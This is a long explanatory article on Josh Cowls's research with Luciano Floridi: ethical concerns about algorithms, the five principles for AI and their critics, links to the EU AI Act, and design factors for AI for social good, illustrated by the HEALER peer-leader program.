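# Josh Cowls on principles for AI ethics and AI for social good

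## Who Josh Cowls is, and the ethical problems of algorithms

Josh Cowls is a British researcher in digital ethics, the study of moral problems raised by data, algorithms and their use. He published most of his work on artificial intelligence between 2018 and 2024, during or soon after his time at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. His most frequent co-author is the philosopher Luciano Floridi. With various colleagues, they identified what can go wrong when algorithms inform decisions, proposed five principles for AI, worked out how to design AI projects with a social purpose, and studied how governments and technology companies use their power.

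### Career and co-authors

Cowls has degrees from Exeter, Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Josh Cowls* page, he was a master's student there from October 2012 to July 2013, a research assistant from September 2013 to August 2015, a research associate from July 2017 to November 2019, and a doctoral student from October 2018 to July 2023. He studied at MIT between the two research posts. In *Josh's bio*, a student page from his time at MIT, he also mentions working as a field organiser for Barack Obama's re-election campaign in New Hampshire. His MIT thesis was about Donald Trump's use of Twitter to win attention and support in the 2016 election. He then returned home to research data ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, according to MIT Comparative Media Studies' *Josh Cowls* page.

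In *The responsible governance of hate speech in app stores*, written for his doctorate, Cowls (2023) examined how Apple and Google governed Parler, a fringe social media platform. The Oxford page still lists his Turing post and doctoral studies as current, but its list of positions stops in July 2023, so it does not reliably show what he does now.

Nearly all the AI papers have between four and thirteen authors. The computer science bibliography dblp lists eleven journal articles that Cowls wrote with Floridi. Huw Roberts is first author on five of them, Floridi and Cowls on two each, and Andreas Tsamados and Francesca Mazzi on one each. Jessica Morley led another paper, on health care, that is not on the list.

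The group often borrows from bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biological research. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for that field. Beneficence is the duty to do good, and non-maleficence is the duty to do no harm. Autonomy means respecting people's decisions, including a decision to refuse treatment. Justice means sharing benefits and burdens fairly. Floridi and Cowls later added a fifth principle for AI.

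### Is correlation enough?

Before he wrote about AI, Cowls studied how very large data sets were affecting social science. In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired* magazine, had argued that with enough data "correlation is enough" because algorithms could find patterns without researchers' theories or hypotheses. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier made a related case in a 2013 book, writing that correlations are quick and easy to calculate, while causes take laborious work to establish.

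In *Causation, Correlation, and Big Data in Social Science Research* (2015), Cowls and Ralph Schroeder, a colleague at the Oxford Internet Institute, checked these claims against how people doing such research worked. They used the 26 interviews that dealt most directly with causation and correlation, from a project with more than 125. They had sought out pioneers rather than a representative sample, and almost all of the 26 interviewees held university posts, in fields from sociology to physics.

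Some interviewees did work much as Anderson described. James Pennebaker, a psychologist at the University of Texas, found that the use of small words such as "I", "the" and "to" in college application essays correlated with how well the students later did. He had not picked the words in advance. Rich Ling, a social scientist in Singapore, admitted that he looked for interesting things in the data first and attached a theory afterwards.

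Others thought this approach could easily mislead. Mike Cafarella, a computer scientist, recalled that for several years the US stock market had closely tracked butter production in Bangladesh. Patrick McSharry, who worked on forecasting at Oxford, explained that if you compare whatever you want to predict with 100 unrelated series, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, about five will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99 per cent.

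Cowls and Schroeder concluded that the "end of theory" was an exaggeration, but found a real drift towards research without theory. They used a textbook definition of causation with three conditions: the two variables are correlated, the cause comes before the effect, and the researcher has ruled out other variables. Science needs explanations that fit into what researchers already know, but applied work can often skip the third condition. A shop that finds that buyers of one product tend to buy another can act on the correlation for as long as it is profitable, without knowing why it holds. Cowls and Schroeder saw the danger in applied work, where an insurer might refuse cover because of a driving pattern, or a government might watch the wrong person because of a statistical category. They called for new regulation because outsiders often cannot check such work for transparency or reproducibility.

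The interviews are fairly weak evidence for the larger claim. Early adopters have reasons to defend their field, and their opinions of their methods don't show how often they publish bare correlations. Still, Monroe, Pan and colleagues (2015) argued much the same for political science, finding big data compatible with both formal theory and causal inference.

### Six concerns and one hospital

Much like the shop, a hospital that ranks patients by risk wants a number that works. But patients may get less care because of that number, so it matters a good deal where the number came from.

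In 2016 Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, including Floridi, mapped six ethical concerns about algorithms. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), with Cowls as third of seven authors, updated the map in *The Ethics of Algorithms*. They searched four databases for work from November 2016 to March 2020, found 4,891 separate papers, and reviewed 118 of them after two rounds of screening, along with 37 other articles and books. The map follows a decision in which an algorithm turns data into evidence and the evidence prompts an action. Three concerns are about the evidence (inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided), two are about the effects of the action (unfair outcomes and transformative effects), and the sixth, traceability, applies to both.

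Suppose a hospital buys software to score every patient's risk of getting worse and sends extra nurses to those with the highest scores. Several of this invented hospital's problems come from cases in the review.

Its score is a probability based on correlations the software found in old records, so the evidence is *inconclusive*. Such software uses vital signs and the past success of treatments, but not other things that affect recovery, such as a patient's will to live. Overall survival rates can also mislead. Suppose ward A saves 95 per cent of its mild cases and 60 per cent of its severe ones, while ward B saves 90 and 50 per cent. Ward A does better with both, but if four-fifths of A's patients are severe cases and four-fifths of B's are mild, A saves 67 per cent overall and B saves 82. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Tsamados and colleagues argue that more data will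 not cure such problems, because old inequalities are already in the records and a bigger data set offers more chance correlations of McSharry's kind. They recommend independent validation of the data, measures that let others reproduce the results, and audits.

A nurse who reads "82" on a screen cannot tell what produced it. The evidence is *inscrutable*, perhaps because the model is too large for anyone to follow or the code is messy. The supplier may also keep changing the model after the hospital has installed it. Remedies include a datasheet for every data set, like those that come with electronic components, and explanations fitted to the person who asks. But too much information can overwhelm the user, and people who know how a system works can game it, which favours those with better digital skills. Tsamados and colleagues therefore treat transparency as a condition that helps or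 hinders other ethical aims, rather than an aim in itself.

If a rural clinic adopts the same software, and it was developed at a research hospital, the model may be designed around staff and equipment that the clinic lacks, and its advice on who should get what will then be wrong. This is *misguided* evidence, which can arise without anyone being prejudiced. The review uses "bias" in the neutral sense of a deviation from a standard, which can enter through the data or, as here, through a change of setting. To counter it, developers can pilot the model in several places, open it to outside scrutiny, or even add a second statistical bias to offset the first. They can also fall into what Andrew Selbst and colleagues call a trap by overlooking that the best solution may involve no technology, such as hiring another nurse.

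*Unfair outcomes* are a separate matter, because a score can be accurate on average and still treat groups differently. The review's main medical case is real. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that, under an algorithm used to manage the health of millions of people in the United States, white patients got measurably better care than comparable Black patients. Removing race from the data would not reliably prevent this, since a postcode can stand in for it. Nor do researchers agree on what fairness is. One survey found up to 21 definitions, and four have become prominent:

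- anti-classification, where the model makes no explicit use of protected traits such as race, or of proxies for them;
- classification parity, where error rates are equal across groups;
- calibration, where a given score means the same risk in every group;
- statistical parity, where the average predicted risk is equal across groups.

These generally conflict, as the hospital example shows. If there are 100 patients in each of two groups, the software might flag 40 in the first group, of whom 30 get worse, and 20 in the second, of whom 15 do. Among the patients it does not flag, 6 of 60 get worse in the first group and 8 of 80 in the second. A flag therefore means a 75 per cent risk in both groups, and no flag means a 10 per cent risk in both. But the software raises a false alarm for 10 of the 64 patients in the first group who stay stable (16 per cent) and for only 5 of the 77 in the second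 (6 per cent). The average predicted risk is also different, at 36 per cent in the first group and 23 per cent in the second. The software is calibrated but fails classification parity and statistical parity, even though it has no programming error. Somebody has to choose which measure to satisfy, and according to the review, a fairness measure cannot "optimise around" the inequalities that made one group sicker.

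*Transformative effects*, in the map, are changes in how people live and see themselves, chiefly losses of autonomy and privacy. A patient with a low score may not know that the score exists, would probably not understand it, and has nobody to appeal to. She also cannot easily opt out. The software classifies her by comparing her with similar people, so their records expose her even if she withholds her own. The authors infer that individual privacy depends on the privacy of groups. They favour involving patients in the design and letting them amend or reverse decisions later. They also point to differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results so that they barely depend on any one person's record.

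Suppose a low-scoring patient then dies. *Traceability* is the problem of finding out what went wrong and who is responsible. The doctor deferred to the software, the hospital trusted the supplier, and the supplier may have bought data of unknown origin. Each can blame the algorithm, which is called "agency laundering". The review suggests Floridi's approach, which holds everyone who causally contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is reason to excuse them. The purpose is repair rather than punishment. This approach gives each party a motive to fix its part of the system, but it does not settle who should compensate the family.

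Tsamados and colleagues say the six categories have held up over time. Their review gives this claim only limited support, because they used the same categories to organise the literature. They name one topic that the original map missed, the use of AI for social good. Their search ended in March 2020, before chatbots built on large language models came into general use.

### From one patient to a whole society

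Morley, Machado and colleagues (2020), in *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care*, applied the same map to medicine. Cowls was the fourth of seven authors. The preprint draws on about 147 papers and the published version on 156. They left out problems common to all digital health, such as consent and data ownership, and asked at what level each remaining problem appears. They used Floridi's idea of a level of abstraction, which is the set of concepts chosen to describe a system for a given purpose. For example, a buyer, an architect and a plumber attend to different things in the same house. The table gives the main problems they found at six levels.

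| Level | Evidence | Outcomes and effects | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Wrong or missed diagnosis | Surveillance, loss of autonomy | Blame for patients as "bad users" |
| Interpersonal | Less trust between doctor and patient | Loss of doctors' skills, overreliance on software | Doubt over the doctor's liability |
| Group | The same error at scale, worse for some groups | Discrimination against groups that look high-risk | A reputation for neglecting one's health |
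| Institution | Money and staff in the wrong places | One set of values about good care, at scale | Unclear liability, which may halt adoption |
| Sector | Excessive data sharing with companies | New tools locked up in private firms | As for institutions |
| Society | Poorer public health care | Unequal health | Unequal say over the rules |

The levels are useful because a fault at one level can cause harm at the next. A faulty algorithm can repeat an error for thousands of patients, whereas a doctor who misreads a case harms only one. If a heart monitor is less accurate on darker skin, a user can get poor advice, fall ill anyway, and appear to have ignored the warnings. Across a population, people of colour may then seem careless about their health, and an insurer can hold this against them. An analysis of the single user would reveal only a defective monitor.

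The review is more concrete about liability than the general map is. Current law implies that the clinician is at fault, because it treats the algorithm as a diagnostic aid, like a blood test. But clinicians cannot inspect the software as they might question a test, and a hospital, a retailer, a regulator and the people who supplied the training data are also involved. Explanations might help, although patients may not rank them first. In British "citizens' juries" in 2019, members of the public considered AI for diagnosing strokes and for matching kidney donors, and in both cases they strongly preferred accuracy to explanation. Morley and colleagues suspect that the urgency of the two scenarios contributed to this preference.

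They end with eleven considerations for policymakers, including which tasks to delegate to AI, what should count as evidence that it works, and how patients can seek redress. They also report large gaps. Research is siloed and focuses on individual harms. New rules mostly cover medical products and miss the wellness industry, whose apps let people bypass the health system. Technical fixes for biased data remain relatively untested, and they found that equality of care and the fair distribution of benefits had "barely even been considered". Their review is limited to work in English, and it catalogues the harms that scholars discuss without measuring how often they happen.

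Not all later reviewers have used the map. *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, a scoping review in *Frontiers in Digital Health*, instead sorted the patient-related issues in 227 papers under the four principles of bioethics, and found the principles comprehensive enough to serve as a foundation for governing AI in medicine. The principles are so broad that almost any complaint about a risk score will fit under harm or injustice. They would be less help with the hospital's first decision, which is whether to retrain the model, replace the supplier or stop using the score.

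## Five principles for AI: how they were derived and what critics say

The four bioethics principles are broad enough to be useful headings for sorting lists of AI principles, many of which had been published by 2018. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) worried about this "principle proliferation" because similar lists would be redundant, while differing lists would cause confusion and let organisations choose whichever principles suited them.

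### Six documents and 47 principles

Floridi and Cowls compared six documents. Each was less than three years old, dealt with AI's impact on society as a whole, and came from a reputable organisation with many kinds of stakeholder and at least national scope. The six were:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a January 2017 conference linked to the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit;
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from a University of Montreal forum in November 2017;
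- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a December 2017 draft from the engineering association IEEE;
- a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission;
- five principles for an AI code from a House of Lords committee in April 2018;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, researchers and civil society groups.

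Together these gave them 47 principles. They used 18 of Asilomar's 23 principles, which make up more than a third of the 47, and three of the Partnership's eight tenets, because the other five were about the organisation's own objectives. With the House of Lords' five, that makes 26, so the other three documents must supply 21.

Floridi and Cowls left out the five Asilomar principles under the heading "research issues", which they considered too specific to academia and industry. One of the five is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. This is an odd omission from a framework for AI in society, since the public would bear much of the risk of a race between developers. Floridi and Cowls did keep Asilomar's separate warning about an arms race.

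Floridi, Cowls and colleagues had already published the results of the comparison in *AI4People* (2018). AI4People was a European forum that began work in February 2018. Floridi chaired its scientific committee of 12 experts, and Cowls was the rapporteur. The 2019 paper explains the method more fully and adds a table showing which principles each document contains.

### What the principles mean

*Beneficence* means that AI should promote the well-being of people and the planet. *Non-maleficence* covers privacy, security and caution about AI's possible future capabilities. It is a separate principle because a system can do a lot of good and still harm someone. The six documents leave it unclear whether the duty to do no harm applies to developers or to the technology ("Frankenstein or his monster"). In the 2018 paper, the aim is to prevent harm from either source. *Justice* can mean correcting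 past discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, or preventing new harms such as damage to social insurance. *Autonomy* concerns who gets to decide.

The fifth principle, *explicability*, comes from a problem with the medical analogy. The roles of doctor and patient are clear in a clinic, but people can be in either role with AI. A small fraction of humanity is building systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. Floridi and Cowls therefore ask how an AI system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability).

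They argue that the other four principles depend on the answers. People can't tell whether a system is beneficial or harmful without understanding what it does, or sensibly choose to hand over a decision without knowing how the system would act in their place. Justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable after a serious failure, which requires some understanding of why it happened.

### Deciding to delegate

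People who adopt AI willingly give up some of their autonomy, whereas patients in medicine typically lose it against their will, for instance when they lose mental capacity. Floridi and Cowls propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, or "meta-autonomy", in which humans keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. People may delegate a decision for a good reason, such as better results, but must be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

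The model allows people to delegate a great deal to AI, as long as they choose to and can reverse the decision. But a decision need only be overridable "in principle", and people who have lost the skill to do a task themselves gain little from being able to override the AI. Floridi and colleagues themselves warn that people may lose skills in fields such as aviation and diagnosis, and with them the ability to cope when AI fails. The model also doesn't specify which humans should decide. For example, a hospital manager can exercise meta-autonomy by delegating triage to software, even if the patients had no part in that choice.

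Both gaps matter for a dispute among AI leaders in November 2026. Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. The decide-to-delegate model would rule out any permanent surrender. It gives less guidance on a large transfer of power that a majority chose and could formally revoke, but had come to depend on. It would help to follow AI4People's recommendation to work out, with public participation, which tasks nobody should delegate to AI.

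### How far do the documents agree?

The 2019 table has 30 cells for the six original documents, and 27 are filled. The IEEE document has no mark for autonomy or justice, and the Partnership's has none for autonomy, so only four of the six state autonomy explicitly. Floridi and Cowls call the overlap "impressive and reassuring". The overlap looks less tidy when the marks are replaced with the wording that the two papers cite.

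| Document | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Justice | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Common good | Arms race, self-improving AI | Humans choose whether to delegate | Shared benefit and prosperity | Transparency |
| Montreal | Well-being of all sentient creatures | Developers work against risks | Promote human autonomy | End discrimination | No term cited |
| IEEE | Human well-being | Avoid misuse | None | None | Transparency, accountability |
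| European Group | Dignity, sustainability | Privacy | Freedom to set one's own norms | Equal access, solidarity | Accountability (2018 paper), transparency (2019) |
| House of Lords | Common good | Privacy | No AI power to hurt or deceive | Flourishing alongside AI | Intelligibility |
| Partnership | Benefit as many people as possible | Secure constraints | None | Respect for all parties' interests | Understandable, interpretable |

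Software that made factory farming more efficient might meet IEEE's standard of beneficence but not Montreal's. The House of Lords principle listed under autonomy limits what machines may do, and would fit just as well under non-maleficence. For explicability, the papers cite no wording from Montreal, and they describe the European Group's principle in two ways. They also don't show which of the 47 principles went under which heading, so readers can't repeat the sorting.

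Floridi and Cowls acknowledge some of this. They say that the meaning of each principle is contested and that similar terms often mean different things. They also concede that all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and name China as an important absence. The selection probably made agreement more likely in another way, because organisations with many kinds of stakeholder tend to publish what all of them can accept. The comparison is good evidence that these bodies worried about the same topics, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on what to do about a particular system.

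### Twenty recommendations and the EU AI Act

AI4People was meant to go further than principles, and the 2018 paper makes 20 recommendations, mostly for European policymakers:

- *Assess* (3): whether courts and other institutions can remedy harm from AI, which tasks to keep from AI, and whether current regulation has enough ethical grounding to keep pace.
- *Develop* (8): a framework for explaining socially significant decisions, legal procedures for examining algorithms in court, audits, a redress process, measures of trustworthiness, an EU oversight agency, a European observatory, and legal templates for people working with machines.
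- *Incentivise* (6), with money: socially preferable and green AI, European research, work across disciplines, ethical and legal review within research projects, test zones with lighter regulation, and research on public opinion.
- *Support* (3): professional codes of conduct, company boards' capacity to take responsibility for ethics, and education.

Several of these have counterparts in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. The proposed oversight agency was supposed to resemble the European Medicines Agency, evaluating products scientifically and monitoring them after release. The Act instead divides oversight between the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most other systems. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.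 Providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance before sale, which is very different from how Europe approves drugs, but the Act does require them to monitor their systems afterwards and report serious incidents.

AI4People proposed test zones that would be "lawfully de-regulated". The Act's nearest equivalent is the regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a system under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for damage to others. The Act is quite close to AI4People on explanations, since it gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. These similarities don't prove that AI4People influenced the law, because many other groups were asking for similar things.

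### Did the EU and the OECD adopt the framework?

The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for AI. Floridi and Cowls say that these guidelines "largely adopted" their framework. They say the guidelines then influenced the AI principles that reached 42 countries through the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In their table, they give both bodies full marks on all five principles.

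This was true of the Group's first version. The draft of December 2018 had five principles, starting with beneficence ("do good"), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019). The Group then received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's page *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final version, AI HLEG's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019), has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence remains only as a general statement that AI should improve well-being. The 2019 paper came out that summer, after the final guidelines, so its full marks are generous.

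The Group's guidelines kept explicability, a success for a term that AI4People had put forward only a few months earlier. According to Freshfields' *Building trustworthy AI*, they ask that the division of work between humans and AI leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice", which is looser than the decide-to-delegate model's requirement that humans be able to take any decision back. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* notes that the Group also accepted that its principles could conflict, with no fixed way to resolve the conflict.

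The OECD also has five principles, but they are not the same five. It treats explainability and accountability separately, gives robustness and safety a principle of their own, and has no separate heading for autonomy. Floridi and Cowls can fit all this into their framework, but that is better evidence of the framework's breadth than of its adoption. The later documents also don't independently confirm the original finding. Floridi and Cowls disclose in their 2019 paper that Floridi chaired AI4People's committee and sat on the High-Level Expert Group, and they say that the Group influenced the OECD.

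### Can principles change what developers do?

Brent Mittelstadt, who led the original mapping of algorithmic ethics, accepts that AI ethics seems to have settled on principles like those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he doubts that they will work as well outside medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a formal duty to put the patient first, whereas companies that develop AI owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, and institutions such as ethics committees that turn principles into everyday practice. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licences, but most software engineers don't need a licence to work.

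He also argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the specific rules people derive from it. The hospital's staff might all endorse justice and still disagree about whether its risk score should be calibrated or have equal error rates. Each choice needs its own justification, but developers currently make many of them as they see fit.

Floridi and Cowls could reply that they never offered a guarantee. They describe the framework as an "architecture" for laws, standards and practices, and AI4People recommended audits, redress and professional codes modelled on those of doctors and lawyers. Mittelstadt's remedies overlap with these, but he also proposes licences for developers of high-risk systems and more scrutiny of companies' business models. His criticism applies most strongly to organisations that adopt the five principles but ignore AI4People's 20 recommendations.

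Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless, isolated from an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics, and toothless. He uses the five principles of Floridi and Cowls as an example. Nobody opposes beneficence, he argues, but AI can help humans while its carbon emissions hurt other creatures. He also cites an experiment in which telling software developers and students to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions. In interviews he cites from five companies developing AI, everyone said ethics was important but that their development work did not take it into account.

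These studies support the charge that principles are toothless fairly well, though they are small and tested voluntary ethics without enforcement. Munn's further claim, that principles are a dangerous distraction from better approaches, is harder to support. The EU published ethics guidelines and then passed a binding law, so publishing principles does not always prevent regulation. AI4People also already recommends auditing, one of the alternatives Munn favours.

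Munn and other critics also suspect that technology companies like ethical principles because they help delay regulation. The 2019 paper discloses that Facebook, Google and a British public research council supported Floridi's work, and that Cowls had a studentship from the Alan Turing Institute. The funding does not show that either company shaped the conclusions, and AI4People did call for a regulator and compulsory insurance for some AI products. Still, the funding is a reason to let outsiders check how the 47 principles were sorted. Such ties were common in the field. Mittelstadt, for example, discloses that DeepMind money had paid for some of his conference travel.

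### Is explicability a principle?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to explicability, the only new principle of the five. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. Similarly, a bank should explain why it refused a loan, but its fraud alerts only have to be accurate, because the customer can confirm the payment. He also argues that a strict rule of explicability would forbid software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster.

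The "catch" concerns high-stakes decisions, where someone checking an explanation has to know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins says that if people already know this, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without opaque machine learning.

Robbins's first point is good, and AI4People partly accepts it by asking for explanations only of "socially significant decisions". The EU AI Act's right to an explanation also depends on the kind of decision. The catch is less convincing, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. In a well-known case, a model for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The data showed this pattern only because hospitals had given asthmatic patients more intensive care. A doctor who sees that rule will know to reject it, even if she could never write a complete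 formula for the risk. Robbins also concentrates on explanations that give the user control over a decision, so his argument mostly doesn't address accountability, the other half of explicability.

Other critics say that explicability is redundant, because doctors who must avoid harm and obtain informed consent already have to understand and explain their tools. Floridi and Cowls invite this objection by saying that explicability serves the other principles. Defenders answer that the principles of bioethics have always linked general moral theory to the needs of practice, and that explicability does the same for a technology whose workings are unusually hard to see. A hospital should demand much the same from a supplier whether explicability is a fifth principle or a condition for the other four.

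Buijsman (2026) continues the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, giving reasons to require explainability. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that opacity is a serious problem in areas such as criminal justice and health care, but want to put explainability "in its place" and focus on whether decisions are justifiable.

### Is there a consensus at all?

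Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, rejects the idea of convergence. Downes (2025) took a typical list of AI principles from Google's AI search and looked for cases where people don't follow them. Accountability, for instance, conflicts with privacy. Researchers may promise a community in the far north that they will destroy its data, but another department may insist on keeping it in case someone later alleges a human rights violation. In his experience, the more powerful party usually wins. In *On ethical AI principles*, Downes (2026) concludes that such lists express a political position and that no set of principles has a consensus behind it. He has said he is targeting Floridi's work, and in a comment on *MIT* (2026), a blog post about the five principles, he wrote that the framework fails both because not everyone supports every element and because people disagree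 once anyone defines the elements precisely.

The first complaint shows that people often break or reject the principles, but it doesn't contradict the narrower finding that six organisations wrote down similar ones. The second is close to what Floridi and Cowls themselves say about contested meanings.

Dron and George (2026) reply in *A matter of principle* that Downes treats principles as universal laws. They see principles as starting points that help people describe and argue about a dilemma, and that are supposed to mean different things in different settings. For example, the ban on hurting people works differently in a boxing ring and a kindergarten, and everyone involved understands this.

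This defence supports the use of principles but somewhat weakens the claim of convergence, because agreement on starting points means little if people can draw any conclusion from them. Dron and George also compared general lists of AI principles with lists written for education. Of the 20 principles they identified, nine appeared only in the education literature. Floridi and Cowls expected each sector to develop its own rules within their framework, but if other sectors add as many principles, the five headings will have to become even broader to cover them all.

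## Designing and measuring AI for social good

Cowls and his colleagues wrote more detailed rules of their own for AI projects with a social purpose. Researchers were already using AI to predict septic shock, stop poachers and find students at risk of failing, but some well-meant projects had gone badly. Doctors rejected IBM's cancer software, for example, because it gave faulty treatment suggestions. IBM had trained it on synthetic data, and it relied on US medical protocols that don't apply everywhere.

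Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, define AI for social good (AI4SG) as designing, developing and deploying AI systems in ways that prevent, reduce or resolve problems affecting human life or the natural world, or that enable socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. A project could meet this definition and still do damage elsewhere. In 2021, Cowls and three colleagues added the condition that it must not introduce new harms or worsen existing inequalities.

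For the 2020 paper, they searched five databases between October 2018 and May 2019, combining "social good" and terms for AI with subjects such as health care and climate change. They analysed 27 projects, including failures, and picked seven as the most representative. An earlier preprint by Cowls, King and colleagues, *Designing AI for Social Good*, calls this "desk research", while the published paper calls it a systematic review. They chose the seven cases partly for their potential to corroborate the factors the cases were supposed to reveal, so the cases are more useful as illustrations of those factors than as evidence for them.

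### The seven factors

Each factor comes with a best practice for designers. The first factor is *falsifiability and incremental deployment*, for which designers should set requirements that a test could show to be unmet, above all for safety, and test them in steps from the lab to the outside world. A single failed test can show that a system is unsafe, though no amount of testing can prove it safe in every setting. For example, the developers of software that plans ranger patrols against poachers had assumed fairly flat ground, and learned only in field trials that their "optimal" routes were wrong.

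*Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors* are for systems that predict problems. If a school judges teachers by how many of their students are at high risk, and the risk score depends heavily on maths grades, a teacher can improve the figures by inflating grades. Designers should therefore keep non-causal indicators from skewing the response, and sometimes limit what people know about how inputs affect outputs.

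*Receiver-contextualised intervention* means fitting the system's advice to the person who receives it. Designers should consult users and the people affected, and respect users' right to ignore or change what the system proposes. One program reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take their medicine, learns from their responses when to interrupt, and tries again later if they decline. The anti-poaching software was less flexible, because a ranger who found the route blocked could not ask for another and had to either stop using the software or climb over the obstacle.

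One factor combines *receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes*. Designers should choose a level of abstraction that suits the system and the audience, give arguments that are "rationally and suitably persuasive", and by default let people know what the system is for.

Under *privacy protection and data subject consent*, designers should respect the threshold of consent established for a data set. Researchers who wanted to monitor handwashing in hospitals used depth images, which don't identify people, instead of video. They lost some visual detail, but their system still did better than existing ones. The rule protects people less when the threshold is low. For example, an ethics committee approved a study that used photographs from a dating site to train software to detect sexuality, although the site's users had not really agreed to this use.

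*Situational fairness* requires designers to remove variables and proxies that are irrelevant to the outcome, unless they help with inclusion, safety or another ethical aim. A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who said they were expecting a baby and ignored women who said the same, so it needed to take more account of gender. But the rule does little about variables that are relevant because of past discrimination, such as a postcode that predicts arrests because police have patrolled that district more heavily.

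The last factor, *human-friendly semanticisation*, is that designers should not hinder people's ability to give meaning to things. Software can predict how courts will interpret the word "violation" from past cases, but if judges let it define the word, they can no longer refine the meaning as circumstances change. The medicine reminders are a better use of AI because they take over a repetitive task that can strain the relationship between patients and carers, leaving carers more time for companionship.

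### Choosing peer leaders for HIV prevention

HEALER, a program developed with a Los Angeles shelter for homeless young people, is the case that shows most about explanation. The shelter could train only a few young people at a time to spread information about HIV. Yadav, Kamar and colleagues (2016) explain in *HEALER* that the program built a map of friendships from Facebook contacts and recommended whom to invite to each of several training sessions. It used a method for planning under uncertainty because some of the mapped friendships might not exist and nobody could see exactly how information spread. Officials reported back after each session, and the program updated its plan.

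They found its choices very counter-intuitive. An invented example shows why. Ana and Ben each have six friends, five of whom they share. Cal has only four friends, none of whom Ana or Ben knows. If the shelter trains Ana and Ben, the two most popular, they can tell seven friends between them, whereas Ana and Cal could tell ten.

Floridi and colleagues describe three levels at which HEALER's developers could have explained such a choice.

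| Level | What an official might hear | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | This pair should reach 10 people, and yours 7 | Gives the score without the reason |
| Social connections | Here is the map of who knows whom | Officials assume that the best-connected people are the best choice |
| Teaching purpose | Here is why, in ideas you already use | The familiar idea may not be the real reason |

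According to Floridi and colleagues, the developers chose the third level after testing explanations on users. They considered explanations that left out the utility calculation, even though it produced the decision, and used familiar concepts such as how central a person is in the network. But centrality, which would favour Ben over Cal, had misled officials at the second level.

An explanation can leave out the calculation and still be honest, as long as it doesn't replace the real reason with a more persuasive one. "Ana and Ben mostly know the same people" doesn't mention utilities, but it is true, easy to check, and the reason the program ranks Cal higher.

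The developers' later work came close to this. In *Explanations Systems for Influential Maximizations Algorithms*, Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2017) trained simple decision trees to distinguish HEALER's selections from random ones. They used measures such as the number of friends and left out harder terms such as marginal gain, the number of extra people one more leader would reach. Their system looked for a measure that separated HEALER's choice from the user's and showed the user what value an optimal choice should have. They gave up some accuracy to make the rules easier to understand.

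They tested this on about 200 online crowdworkers, who picked two influential people in simulated networks of 20. Of the workers who saw a short explanation, 36 per cent changed their choice to satisfy the stated rule and about 8.5 per cent found HEALER's own answer, compared with 24 per cent and 4 per cent of those who saw no explanation. With long explanations, fewer than 5 per cent satisfied the rule. This is decent evidence for keeping explanations short, though none of it came from shelter officials.

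However, the rules describe a pattern in HEALER's answers, which may not be how HEALER reached them. The explanation system is also built on the assumption that the user is wrong and HEALER is right, so it can only produce reasons in HEALER's favor. An official who knows that Cal left town last week would still get a reason to invite him. *Influence Maximization for Social Good* (2019), a thesis proposal from the same project, proposes studying which reasons are most likely to persuade officials to adopt the program's solutions. An explanation like that would probably not be "rationally" persuasive, as the best practice requires, even if it were "suitably persuasive". *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019) reports that officials could change HEALER's recommendations, but this is much less useful if the explanation hides the program's mistakes.

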